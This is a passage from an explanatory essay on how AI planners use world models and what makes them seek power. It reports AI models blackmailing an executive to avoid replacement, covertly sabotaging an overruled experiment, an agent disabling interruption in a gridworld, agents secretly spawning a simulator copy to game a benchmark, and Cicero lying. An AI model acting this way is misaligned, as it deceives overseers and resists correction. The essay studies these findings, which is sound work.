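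## Can the model sit outside the network, in code or a tool?

A planner's model can be outside its neural network. AlphaZero, for example, searches with rules that its programmers wrote. A scaffolded agent, meaning a language model run inside software that gives it memory and tools, can get predictions from several other places.

Suppose a railway bridge closes and the train company asks such an agent to write a new timetable. If the company already has a simulator of the line, the agent can enter a draft timetable and read off the delays. If it doesn't, the agent can write one. A program like this is a *code world model*. It simulates an environment so that an agent can test plans in it, and a language model usually writes it.

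The agent can also use a language model to predict what its actions would do. In RAP, a method introduced by Shibo Hao and colleagues in 2023, a language model proposes actions and then, given a second prompt, predicts the state that each action leads to. A tree search explores the results. WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent from 2024, uses a language model to describe the page that each click would bring up, which is safer than testing buttons such as "Confirm purchase" by clicking them.

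The agent can also try the change safely in a *sandbox*, here an isolated copy of the company's booking system. It can load the draft timetable and check that the copy still sells tickets, but this won't show how passengers would feel about having to change trains at midnight.

An agent may have a simulator and not use it. In early 2026, in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Cheng Qian and colleagues offered a world model as a tool to agents that work with images and text. Some agents ran a simulation less than 1% of the time, others misread the results, and having the tool sometimes lowered agents' scores. By Carlsmith's rule, a simulator that the agent never consults is not part of its planning.

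### A language model writes the rules

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write a simulator for each of ten games. They followed the same steps each time:

1. A program plays five games with random moves and records the positions, legal moves and rewards.
2. Gemini receives these records and the rules in ordinary English. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, work out the next position, and decide when the game is over and who has won.
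3. Each recorded move becomes a test. Given the old position and the move, Gemini's program must produce the new position. When a test fails, Gemini gets the error message and revises the program.
4. In a real game, Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, runs 1,000 simulations inside the program before each move.

Five of the games have no hidden information. Gemini needed an average of two attempts to write a program for Connect Four and about five for a chess variant the researchers invented so that it couldn't be in Gemini's training data. For all five, the programs predicted at least 99.9% of new moves correctly.

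The opponent was Gemini itself, choosing its moves directly with the same rules and records in front of it. Each pair played 200 games:

| Game | Won by search in the program | Of which by forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (the rest drawn) | 0 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Generalised chess (invented) | 200 | 189 |

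The players had no list of legal moves, and a player forfeits by trying an illegal move or failing to produce a move. The backgammon result therefore shows that the program could identify legal moves and that Gemini, playing directly, couldn't, but it doesn't show which had the better strategy. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are much better evidence that the search found stronger moves.

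Card games are harder because the player can't see the whole state. For these, Gemini also writes a function that guesses hidden cards that fit what the player has seen. This worked well for some games but not for gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure. After 500 attempts, the program still got only about three quarters of the transitions right, and it forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the true rules. The code approach matched or beat direct play in nine of the ten games overall, all except an invented card game called Hand of War.

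High accuracy doesn't guarantee good play. The backgammon program predicted 99.93% of new moves correctly, but it lost 185 of 200 games to the same search running on the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe these two players as similarly good in every game. Their detailed backgammon results contradict this, and they don't explain the difference.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concludes that passing tests on random games doesn't make a program good enough to plan with. One reason is that random players seldom reach some situations. If a rule comes into play once in 10,000 random moves, five 40-move games have only a 2% chance of including it, so a program that omits the rule will probably pass every test. A good opponent may then steer the game into that situation.

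Once Gemini has finished the program, the search plays these games without it. The researchers also trained a small network inside the programs and let it play without search, as Dreamer's policy does. The network lost all 200 games of Connect Four to the search.

### Games without instructions

Gemini had the rules to work from, but players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a grid, aren't told what the controls do or what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that at launch people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed on their first try, so it helps to work out a move's effect before making it, and an agent that wins by trying everything still scores badly.

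Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that wrote its world model in Python. The agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, running the language model GPT-5.5. It started each game with empty templates for three programs: one for the game's rules, one to reconstruct and draw the game's state, and one for a planner. After making some moves, it wrote its best guess at the rules as code and ran a checker that replayed every past action through that code. The drawn picture had to match the recorded one in every cell.

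Further prompts told the agent to simplify the code, for example by replacing several special cases with one general rule. The agent then used the program to plan, and carried out the plan one action at a time in the real game. After each action, another program compared the predicted result with the actual one and stopped the plan at the first mismatch.

In May 2026, this agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58% using GPT-5.5. With the older GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41%. Results varied widely between games. In one, the GPT-5.5 agent took nearly 1,600 actions without finishing the first level. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong set of rules early on and keeps repairing it instead of looking for a different one.

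The May agent combined so many features that nobody could tell which of them helped. In July, Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared four versions. The first had to keep a description of the game's rules in ordinary text. The second also had to keep a working program. The third had to simplify the program regularly as well, and the fourth added the ready-made templates and the exact check against past pictures. These are their scores on the 25 public games, where 100 means matching the human baseline on every level:

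| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not run | not run | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not run | not run | 98.8 |

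Requiring the agent to write a program improved results in only one of the four settings where we can compare the first two columns. With GPT-5.5 it made results worse, perhaps because writing the program took effort away from the game. The checked version performed best every time, but a better language model usually made more difference than a better way of storing the rules.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both versions completed all 183 levels. The text version took 10,111 actions and the checked version 7,758, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. Each version played each game only once per setting, so small differences may be luck. For example, in one game the checked version with GPT-5.5 scored 85.9 at the lower effort setting but 4.8 at extra high effort.

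Other teams' results are mixed on whether programs help. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) combined a code world model with a method for choosing informative experiments, and raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.5% to 84.3%. Much of that rise probably came from giving GPT-5.5 a decent memory and tools of any kind, since Rodionov's text version had already reached 59% with the same language model at the same effort. In a contest for small open models that ended in June, ARC Prize gave first place to a Tufa Labs agent that wrote and ran Python, while the agents in second and third place just looked at the board and picked moves. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse.

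By December, the benchmark was close to solved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that carries the model's reasoning from one move to the next. On the standard set-up, which carries over only the notes a model chooses to keep, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

### Where the model went

In the July comparison, Rodionov removed the requirement to keep the world model as a program, but the text version of the agent still had to describe its world model in a file called `world_model.md`. It could also write short Python scripts whenever it liked, as long as it didn't have to maintain them. This version did nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't show that a good enough agent can do without a world model.

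The results also make it hard to believe that the text version had no model, because it finished unfamiliar games in 41% fewer actions than people needed, which it couldn't have done by trying things at random. Rodionov raises the alternative that GPT-5.6, which came out after the public games, may have seen them in training. Memory is a weaker explanation for Astra's scores, because ARC Prize tested Astra on private games.

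If the program wasn't needed, part of its contents may have moved into the language model's weights. The weights may hold a great deal about how puzzle games tend to work and how to investigate one, but they stay the same throughout a game, so they can't hold what the agent has just found out about the current game. That information has to be in the conversation so far, in the agent's notes, or in whatever reasoning the software saves between moves.

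There is some evidence about how the world model divides between the network and the software around it. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored at most 62.7% when it carried forward only its own notes, and up to 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, whose score tripled once the software kept its reasoning and compressed long histories instead of dropping them.

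Astra's notes are a kind of code. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models, quotes a sample in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026): "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". The sample records the level, the direction a hub is facing and the length of a mechanism. Marcus feels vindicated but adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

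A capable agent seems to build a model of each game whether or not it is asked to write a program. The model may be partly in Python, partly in private shorthand and partly in reasoning that only the network can use.

### Whose model is it?

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* that a person's mind can include things outside the head. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address and walks there too.

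Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They don't say this about everything a person might look up, but Otto always carries the notebook, finds things in it easily, trusts it, and wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true.

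Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent much like Otto, which scored 76% on the competition's public leaderboard. While it plays ARC-AGI-3, it keeps confirmed rules, hypotheses it has ruled out and reusable scripts in its own files. The games don't change its weights, and its context, the amount of text it can work with at once, is limited. When the context runs out, only the files preserve what it has learned from the games. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the files are part of this agent's model. The case is weaker for a simulator that a railway company owns and that an agent consults once a month and doesn't fully trust.

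The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that connecting a thing to a thinker doesn't make it part of the thinking. A pencil helps a mathematician do a sum, but the pencil doesn't do arithmetic. On their view, Otto has beliefs about his notebook and has to read it to learn where the museum is. Likewise, one could say that only the network has a model and the files are just text until the network reads them.

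Rodionov's scores give this view some support. With extra high effort, GPT-5.5 did better with plain text than GPT-5.4 did with a simplified and checked program. How much an external model helps an agent depends on the network that reads and writes it.

But counting only the network gives the wrong answer for Connect Four. Gemini, the only language model involved, takes no part in the game after writing the program. The system that plays runs 1,000 simulations before every move, and anyone looking for a planner in Gemini's weights would miss it.

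Carlsmith allows a planner, such as the automated chief executive, to consist of parts that don't plan, so his argument doesn't require us to decide where minds end. We need to predict the behaviour of whatever a company deploys. If a network, a program and a search together choose actions because of the results they predict, the combination is a planner with a world model. A simple planning loop can make a system that only predicts into part of such a planner.

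Counting outside code and tools as part of an agent's model could include too much. An agent with web access can look up almost anything, but it would be strange to say that it therefore has a model of everything on the web. An agent can also ask people. The timetable agent might ask a human analyst how passengers would react to a cancelled train and get an answer, but if it asked how the directors would react to losing control of the company's accounts, the analyst would probably raise the alarm.

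A simulator on the agent's own disk would answer both questions. For Carlsmith's purposes, it therefore makes sense to count a source of predictions as part of the agent's model only if the agent could rely on it for the plan in question, even if its operators would object to that plan. Clark and Chalmers require something similar of Otto's notebook, which he can open whenever he wants without anyone's permission.

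### Is a trial in a sandbox a prediction or an action?

When an agent tests a command in a sandbox, the test serves the purpose Craik gave models, because it lets the agent make mistakes with little harm. This is true even though the test changes real files and so looks like acting rather than modelling.

Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar case from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's work on the video game Tetris. Players often turn a falling block to see whether it will fit, because pressing the button takes about a third of a second and imagining the turn takes a second. Kirsh and Maglio called this an *epistemic action*, one that a person takes to learn something rather than to get closer to the goal. A trial in a sandbox is also an epistemic action.

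Whether it is also planning depends on how the agent uses the result. Suppose an agent tries three ways of converting a database on a copy, then uses the best one on the original. It has chosen an action by comparing the consequences of several, with the copy as its model, and it needed little knowledge about databases to do so. The copy also avoids the confounding that misled the planner with the hospital records, because the agent takes the actions itself. If the agent instead runs the first command that occurs to it, sees no error and repeats the command on the original, it has only checked that command without comparing it with alternatives.

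The trial is harmless only if the sandbox can't affect anything outside it. If the copy of the booking system can still send emails, a test that cancels every train may send cancellation notices to thousands of real passengers.

An agent can also obtain a simulator through its own actions. In an audit of older runs, Rodionov found that an agent running GPT-5.4 had apparently started a second copy of the game it was playing. Moves in the second copy didn't count towards the score, so the agent had a perfect simulator that nobody had offered it. In another old run, an agent seems to have downloaded a record of results for its game from the web. Rodionov discarded the results from that version of the test and closed both routes. He also found that simpler agents, with fewer constraints on how they worked, were more likely to do such things.

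These are only two incidents, both in weakly guarded test software. Still, they are a reason not to judge an agent only by the model it starts with, because it may be able to find a tool that predicts what it can't.

### What an overseer can read

A program is far easier to examine than a network. Researchers introduced the Sokoban network DRC in 2019, but no one published a detailed account of how it builds a plan until 2025. An overseer of the timetable agent could open its simulator and see within minutes whether it has a variable for the managers who can revoke the agent's access. The overseer could also run the simulator to see what it predicts in a case the agent hasn't yet faced.

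Rodionov's checked version also prints a warning when the agent can't explain a detail of the picture and patches it by hand. The warnings show readers which details the agent doesn't understand in situations it has already met, but the checker can't warn about a rule that has never come into play.

Reading the program doesn't show whether the agent uses it. Rodionov's May agent had instructions to act through the program that compares predictions with results, but it could still send moves straight to the game. An overseer could check whether the agent uses the simulator as they would with a written plan, by adding an error and seeing whether the agent's next plan changes to match. A good agent might notice and correct the error, which would also show that it was paying attention to the simulator.

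The program may also leave out knowledge stored in the network. The timetable agent could simulate trains and platforms in Python while relying on the network's general knowledge of office life to get the timetable approved. The simulation would contain no managers, so an overseer who inspected it might wrongly conclude that the agent wasn't taking them into account.

Astra is a current example of a system whose notes leave out a lot that it needs. Marcus can quote the notes, and someone who knows the game can decipher them, but Astra scored more than a third lower when it had only the notes to go on. Part of that gap may come from losing track of long games rather than from missing predictions, so it isn't an exact measure of what the notes left out.

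A model that people can inspect also costs more money to maintain. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, keeping a simplified and checked program raised the score from 96.0 to 98.8 but used 3.4 times as much computation, by Rodionov's token-based estimate. A company that wanted only the score would have little reason to pay for that. Overseers who want a model they can read will probably have to require one and check that the agent's choices depend on it.

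## How much of the world must the model cover before a planner has reason to seek power?

An agent that planned using only a simulator of trains and platforms would lack strategic awareness, even if the simulator were excellent, because its model wouldn't represent the effects of gaining and keeping power. The simulator might not include anyone who could switch the agent off. Carlsmith offers two questions as a rough test: What would happen if I had more computing power? What would happen if I tried to stop people turning me off? A strategically aware planner can answer both about as well as a human can, and uses that knowledge when it plans.

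AlphaGo doesn't meet the world-model requirement because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars don't meet it either, though he says he hasn't investigated them. A car that models only its route and the nearby traffic may predict that a cyclist will swerve, but it can't predict that its owner is about to sell it.

### A planner confined to a board

A planner picks the action with the best predicted consequences. If V(*s′*) is the value it assigns to a next state, then an action *a* is worth

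Σ P(*s′* | *s*, do(*a*)) V(*s′*), summed over all next states *s′*.

Only what is in this sum can affect the choice. A planner therefore has reason to seek power only if its model contains states that differ in how much power the planner has, and predicts that one of the planner's own actions leads to the better ones.

AlphaGo would play better with more processors, because it could search further. But its model contains only Go moves and board positions, so no move it considers can lead to a state in which it has more processors. This would be true even if it played perfectly, because its model would still predict only board positions.

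AlphaGo seeks something like power within the game of Go. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps agents with many different objectives in a given environment, and stones that influence the centre of the board help with many different plans. This raises no concern because the power extends only to the stones.

A planner can have a reason to resist interference even if its model covers very little of the world. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 DeepMind paper, presents a set of small test worlds. In one of them, an agent on its way to a goal has to cross a square where, half the time, an interruption permanently stops it. A button elsewhere in the room disables the interruption. Suppose reaching the goal earns 50 points and the detour to the button loses 4. Leaving out the steps that both routes share, going straight to the goal has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 = 25, and going by way of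 the button has a value of 50 − 4 = 46. A planner whose model includes the button will press it, even if the model doesn't include the people who set up the interruption or their reasons for it.

There is therefore no level of coverage below which planners always accept being stopped. Coverage does limit the means a planner can consider and how much power it can have reason to seek, which for the agent in that room is control of one square.

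### Things, people and institutions

A warehouse robot with a model of the physical world might predict that it will stop if its cable comes out. That gives it a reason to guard the cable, but it would guard the cable against an engineer in the same way as against a mouse.

If the robot also models what people believe and how they react, it has more options. It can predict that the engineer will leave the cable alone if she thinks the fault is somewhere else, or that she will come back with a colleague if the robot blocks her way. Lying, persuading and threatening all depend on predictions like these.

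Third, the model must cover institutions. The engineer may be following an order from a manager who answers to a safety committee, and deceiving the engineer achieves nothing if the committee has already cancelled the contract. A system could understand all of this perfectly without seeing any connection to itself. To see a reason to act, the robot must also know that it is the machine in the contract, that it runs on software the company can replace, and that certain people make these decisions.

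These kinds of knowledge combine easily. In the Open Philanthropy review, Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone could easily build a sophisticated autonomous weapon that predicts the important effects of its actions but can't predict that killing its overseer would stop the overseer from shutting it down. The weapon needs to know that dead people can't give orders, and it only has to apply this to its overseer. Proposals to narrow a planner's model have to deal with such inferences.

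### Cicero and the missing off switch

Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, had a good model of people but almost no model of its own situation. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players rarely make much progress alone, so they spend a lot of the game negotiating in private, and they may break their promises.

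On each turn, Cicero predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far. It then revises these predictions and its own orders together over several rounds, assuming that each player wants to do well but also tends to act like a typical human player. This produces a plan for its own orders and those it seeks from a partner. A language model turns the plan into messages, and filters discard the ones that make no sense or would damage Cicero's position. In 40 online games with 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

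Cicero is clearly an agentic planner, and it seeks power over people, since players win Diplomacy by taking territory from each other. But its plans consist of orders to armies and fleets, and none of the states it predicts includes Meta, a server or an off switch. When a fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes and another player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. It had learned what a person might say at that point in a conversation, but the model it used for planning didn't include the real reason for its absence.

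To have strategic awareness, Cicero would have needed a world model with new states and actions, such as a state in which Meta ends the experiment and a message that makes this less likely. A better model of the other players' psychology wouldn't have added these.

Models of organisations can have a similar gap. *Business World Model* (Pang and Sayama, 2026) describes a planner for companies. Pang and Sayama argue that models built for robots or video games don't transfer, because a business has no stable laws like those of physics, and its state consists of customers, products, subscriptions and the relations between them. In their example, a manager asks the system for a 2% cut in the rate at which paying subscribers leave, with at most 20,000 people in a campaign and a revenue loss of no more than 0.01%. A language model interprets the request, and a separate simulation engine calculates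 the effect of each possible discount. The system then proposes campaigns for the manager to choose from.

In this plan, the limit of 20,000 people is a fixed constraint. In a real company, somebody set that limit and could change it. If the model also represented the manager who set the limit and what would persuade her to raise it, the planner could consider getting it raised. In a footnote to his later essay, Carlsmith says more generally that an AI's options depend partly on its world model, because the model determines which options the AI thinks it has.

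| System | Physical surroundings | People | Institutions and its own place in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | none | one opponent's moves | none |
| Self-driving car, as of 2021 | roads and vehicles | short-term movements | none |
| Cicero | none | players' plans and promises | none outside the game |
| Business World Model | none | customers' reactions | the company's trade, but not the planner itself |

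### How well can current systems predict people?

Language models cover far more of human life than any system in the table. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and GPT-4 did just as well on experiments not yet published. The experimenters had assigned people to groups at random, so GPT-4 was predicting the effects of interventions, as a planner must. GPT-4 was noticeably worse at predicting field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey.

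The same year, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular individuals by interviewing 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then giving a language model each transcript and having it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. It did less well at predicting how they would play economic games with strangers. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million human choices from psychology experiments. For nearly all the experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for the purpose.

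These results are impressive, but the people studied were answering questions in a calm setting with little at stake. Someone planning a fraud needs to know whether a particular accountant will check a particular ledger on Friday. An AI planning to resist its operators would also need to predict how they would react to something they had never seen an AI do. Survey averages help only a little with either kind of prediction.

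### Does a system know its own situation?

Researchers call a model's knowledge of its own place in the world *situational awareness*. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, explain it by distinguishing third-person from first-person knowledge. A model may know how companies generally test language models and still fail to behave differently when a company is testing it.

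In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues wrote more than 13,000 questions to measure what AI models know about themselves and their situation. Some are about the model itself, such as whether it can browse the web, and others require it to act on such facts. The best models did much better than chance but much worse than people who answered as though they were the AI. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92.

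Some models now say, unprompted, that they may be in a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated workplaces built to look for misbehaviour. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 of 20, and no model from another company did so in more than two. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

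Situational awareness differs from strategic awareness. A system may be certain that it is in a test yet have no idea what a larger budget would let it do. But to answer Carlsmith's second question, it needs to know that it is a program people can replace.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, provides the best-known evidence that language models can put these kinds of knowledge together. The researchers gave 16 language models access to email at a fictional company. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a news report on the study, describes the set-up. Each model had the mission of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It then found emails showing that the company was adopting a global outlook and would replace the model immediately. The emails also revealed that the executive in charge of the replacement was hiding an affair.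 Other messages said that the remaining decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them wouldn't help.

All 16 models sometimes threatened to expose the executive unless he stopped their replacement. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers removed the threat to the model and its mission, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

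The blackmail appears to involve planning with a model of people, an institution and the system's own place in it. The threat to reveal the executive's affair makes sense only if he can stop the system's replacement, wants to keep the affair secret and will read the email in time. Grok 3 Beta wrote that using the affair as leverage was "risky and unethical" but might be the most effective way to force a delay. The researchers concluded that the models had chosen blackmail deliberately, having "calculated it as the optimal path".

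### Planning or storytelling?

The most obvious objection is that the set-up left the models little else to do. The researchers acknowledge that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real workplaces usually offer better alternatives. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Such an experiment can still show what a model can do, but its blackmail rates aren't estimates of how often models blackmail people in practice.

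The objection that the models were continuing a story is harder to answer. A language model is trained on many stories in which a cornered machine turns on its makers, and almost everything in the emails points to blackmail. Continuing such a story requires knowledge of how plots go, which is much less than knowledge of how executives behave.

Anthropic now partly accepts this explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned from fiction about AI. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

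Summerfield and colleagues compare research of this kind to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers reported their most striking anecdotes and seldom tested more ordinary explanations. A chimp named Nim once produced a 16-sign "sentence" that was mostly repeated requests for an orange. Careful study of the recordings showed that trainers had been cueing the apes without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions and a clear statement of what would count as evidence, without denying that AI systems might scheme.

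The runs without a threat aren't a good enough control, because removing the threat also removes the plot. A better control would keep the drama and change a fact that matters only to a planner. For example, the executive's affair could already be public, or he could have lost the authority to stop the replacement. A planner should then drop the blackmail, since it can no longer prevent the replacement, while a storyteller might well continue. This is another revaluation test, like the one in which rats learned that food had become worthless.

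Other results show that the same knowledge can lead to very different behaviour. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 65% of runs of a simplified version of the affair scenario, but in only 11% when the prompt gave it the role of a "principal". This role adds no information about the executive or the company. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations in which it advises users about their own ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 1% across three tests, including the blackmail scenario. The trained model presumably still had the information about the executive's secret.

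In June 2026, *Narration-of-Thought* reported a replication with models from several companies. The models clearly refused in a corporate espionage scenario. In the blackmail scenario, they refused, hedged or ran out of space while apparently about to refuse. This is good news, but the scenarios had been public for a year, so developers could have trained against them and models could have recognised them. The paper recommends harder and less public tests.

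### Sabotage with a reason

In one scenario from Lynch and colleagues in summer 2026, a model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to a planned experiment. It reads its colleagues' messages and learns that the project lead has made a final decision and restricted the model's right to post objections. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of them still interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, paused the experiment or changed something in 13 of its 20 runs, and told the team.

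In one written explanation, Gemini considered cancelling the job but predicted that this would alert the project lead and others, who would restart it. It concluded that the key was "to intervene subtly". This reasoning compares two actions by how particular people would respond and picks the one that avoids the unwanted response. Reasoning text can mislead, but this is closer to Carlsmith's idea of planning than making a threat that the whole scenario was leading up to.

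The numbers are weak evidence of how often this would happen at work, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures. They also refined this scenario using only some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison between models isn't fair. At least one similar case has occurred outside a laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used piece of software. They interpret the attack as an attempt to make him change his mind.

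A model's behavior may also depend on whether it suspects a test. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes the 2025 study's finding that Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being evaluated. These figures are observational, so they don't establish that suspecting a test made Claude behave better. Whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail seem appropriate. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such pattern in 2026. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't.

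An intervention would be more informative. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented the idea of being in a test, and misbehaviour increased somewhat. So at least in that model, some of the good behaviour depended on how the model represented its own situation.

### What else has to be true

A planner can know exactly what power would bring and still not want it. Garfinkel gives the example of a couch potato who understands money and influence but prefers video games. Carlsmith replies that the same person would probably do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so an apparent lack of interest in power may only be a dislike of effort.

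Carlsmith's 2025 conditions cover motives as well as knowledge. The AI must act on a plan and stick to it, and it must care about some outcome in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to steal computers, however much they would help. The AI must also consider a plan that involves going rogue, and Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons it might not. Most employees never think about embezzling, and would reject the idea if they did. A sociopath with no sense of guilt might fail to notice how easy it would be to rob his elderly neighbour. Relying on the second reason is much riskier, because safety then depends on a very capable system continuing to make a mistake.

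The blackmail study met this condition by giving the models information about the affair and little else to read. An agent that has to find the same information among ten thousand ordinary emails may never consider blackmail.

Finally, going rogue has to be worth it. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company's payment system and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. He lists four things that matter: how happy she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it, and how much she fears failure. To see how they fit together, suppose that her job is worth 2 to her and that $10 million and a life on the run are worth 10. Lying and stealing cost her 3, so success is worth 7, and failure is worth −4. If *p* is her chance of success, stealing is worth

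7*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 4,

which is more than 2 only if *p* is above 6/11, or about 55%. At even odds she keeps her job.

A broader world model can affect every number here, for better or worse. She learns from it about the weak point in the payment system, but also about the auditors and the people the theft would hurt. Thorstad similarly argues that language models, which understand so much about people, are less likely to take a badly worded goal literally. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This argument has limits, because Grok 3 Beta recognised in its reasoning that blackmail was unethical and chose it anyway.

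### Predicting something that has never happened

The employee's world model supplies the probability *p*, but there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate it. The theorems about competent agents don't help, because they don't cover events that can't be repeated. A planner would have to work out *p* from the parts of the plan.

People can sometimes predict the results of something that has never been done. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the explosion. Their guesses ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual figure was a little over 20,000. Nobody had seen such an explosion, but the physicists had measured many of the processes that would produce it. An AI can likewise get a lot of practice at the parts of a takeover, such as obtaining permissions, finding flaws in software and persuading people.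 These parts fit together less predictably than the physical processes in a bomb, though, because people change their behaviour when they find out what someone is planning.

Small errors also compound over the steps of a plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, and the planner thinks each has a 95% chance of success. It will estimate the whole plan's chance of success at 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A planner with the employee's values would go ahead, since her threshold is 55%. But if the true figure for each step is 85%, the plan will work only about 20% of the time.

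How accurate the model must be therefore depends on how close the decision is. If the employee really had a 95% chance of success by any of a dozen routes, she would steal even if she estimated that chance at only 60%. Carlsmith argues that a superintelligent AI might be able to take over so easily and in so many ways that it hardly needs to weigh the risk of failure. In that case, a rough model would be enough. For AI systems that are only somewhat better than people, working among rivals and under supervision, the outcome is much less certain and the details matter more.

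A planner with a mistaken model can still be dangerous. If it underestimates its chances, it may leave a real opportunity alone. But a planner that compares many schemes will tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated, for the same reason that MuZero-style planners can choose actions that look good only because of errors in their learned models. A failed attempt can also do great harm. The fourth step of Carlsmith's argument requires a trillion dollars of damage, and a planner that wrongly expected to succeed could cause that much before anyone stopped it.

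## Does restricting what a system models reduce the danger?

If a planner has to understand people and institutions before it has much reason to seek power over them, developers could try to build planners without that understanding. They could also try to build a system that understands nearly everything but doesn't plan. Researchers have worked on both ideas, and both are harder to carry out than they sound.

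### Planners that know nothing about people

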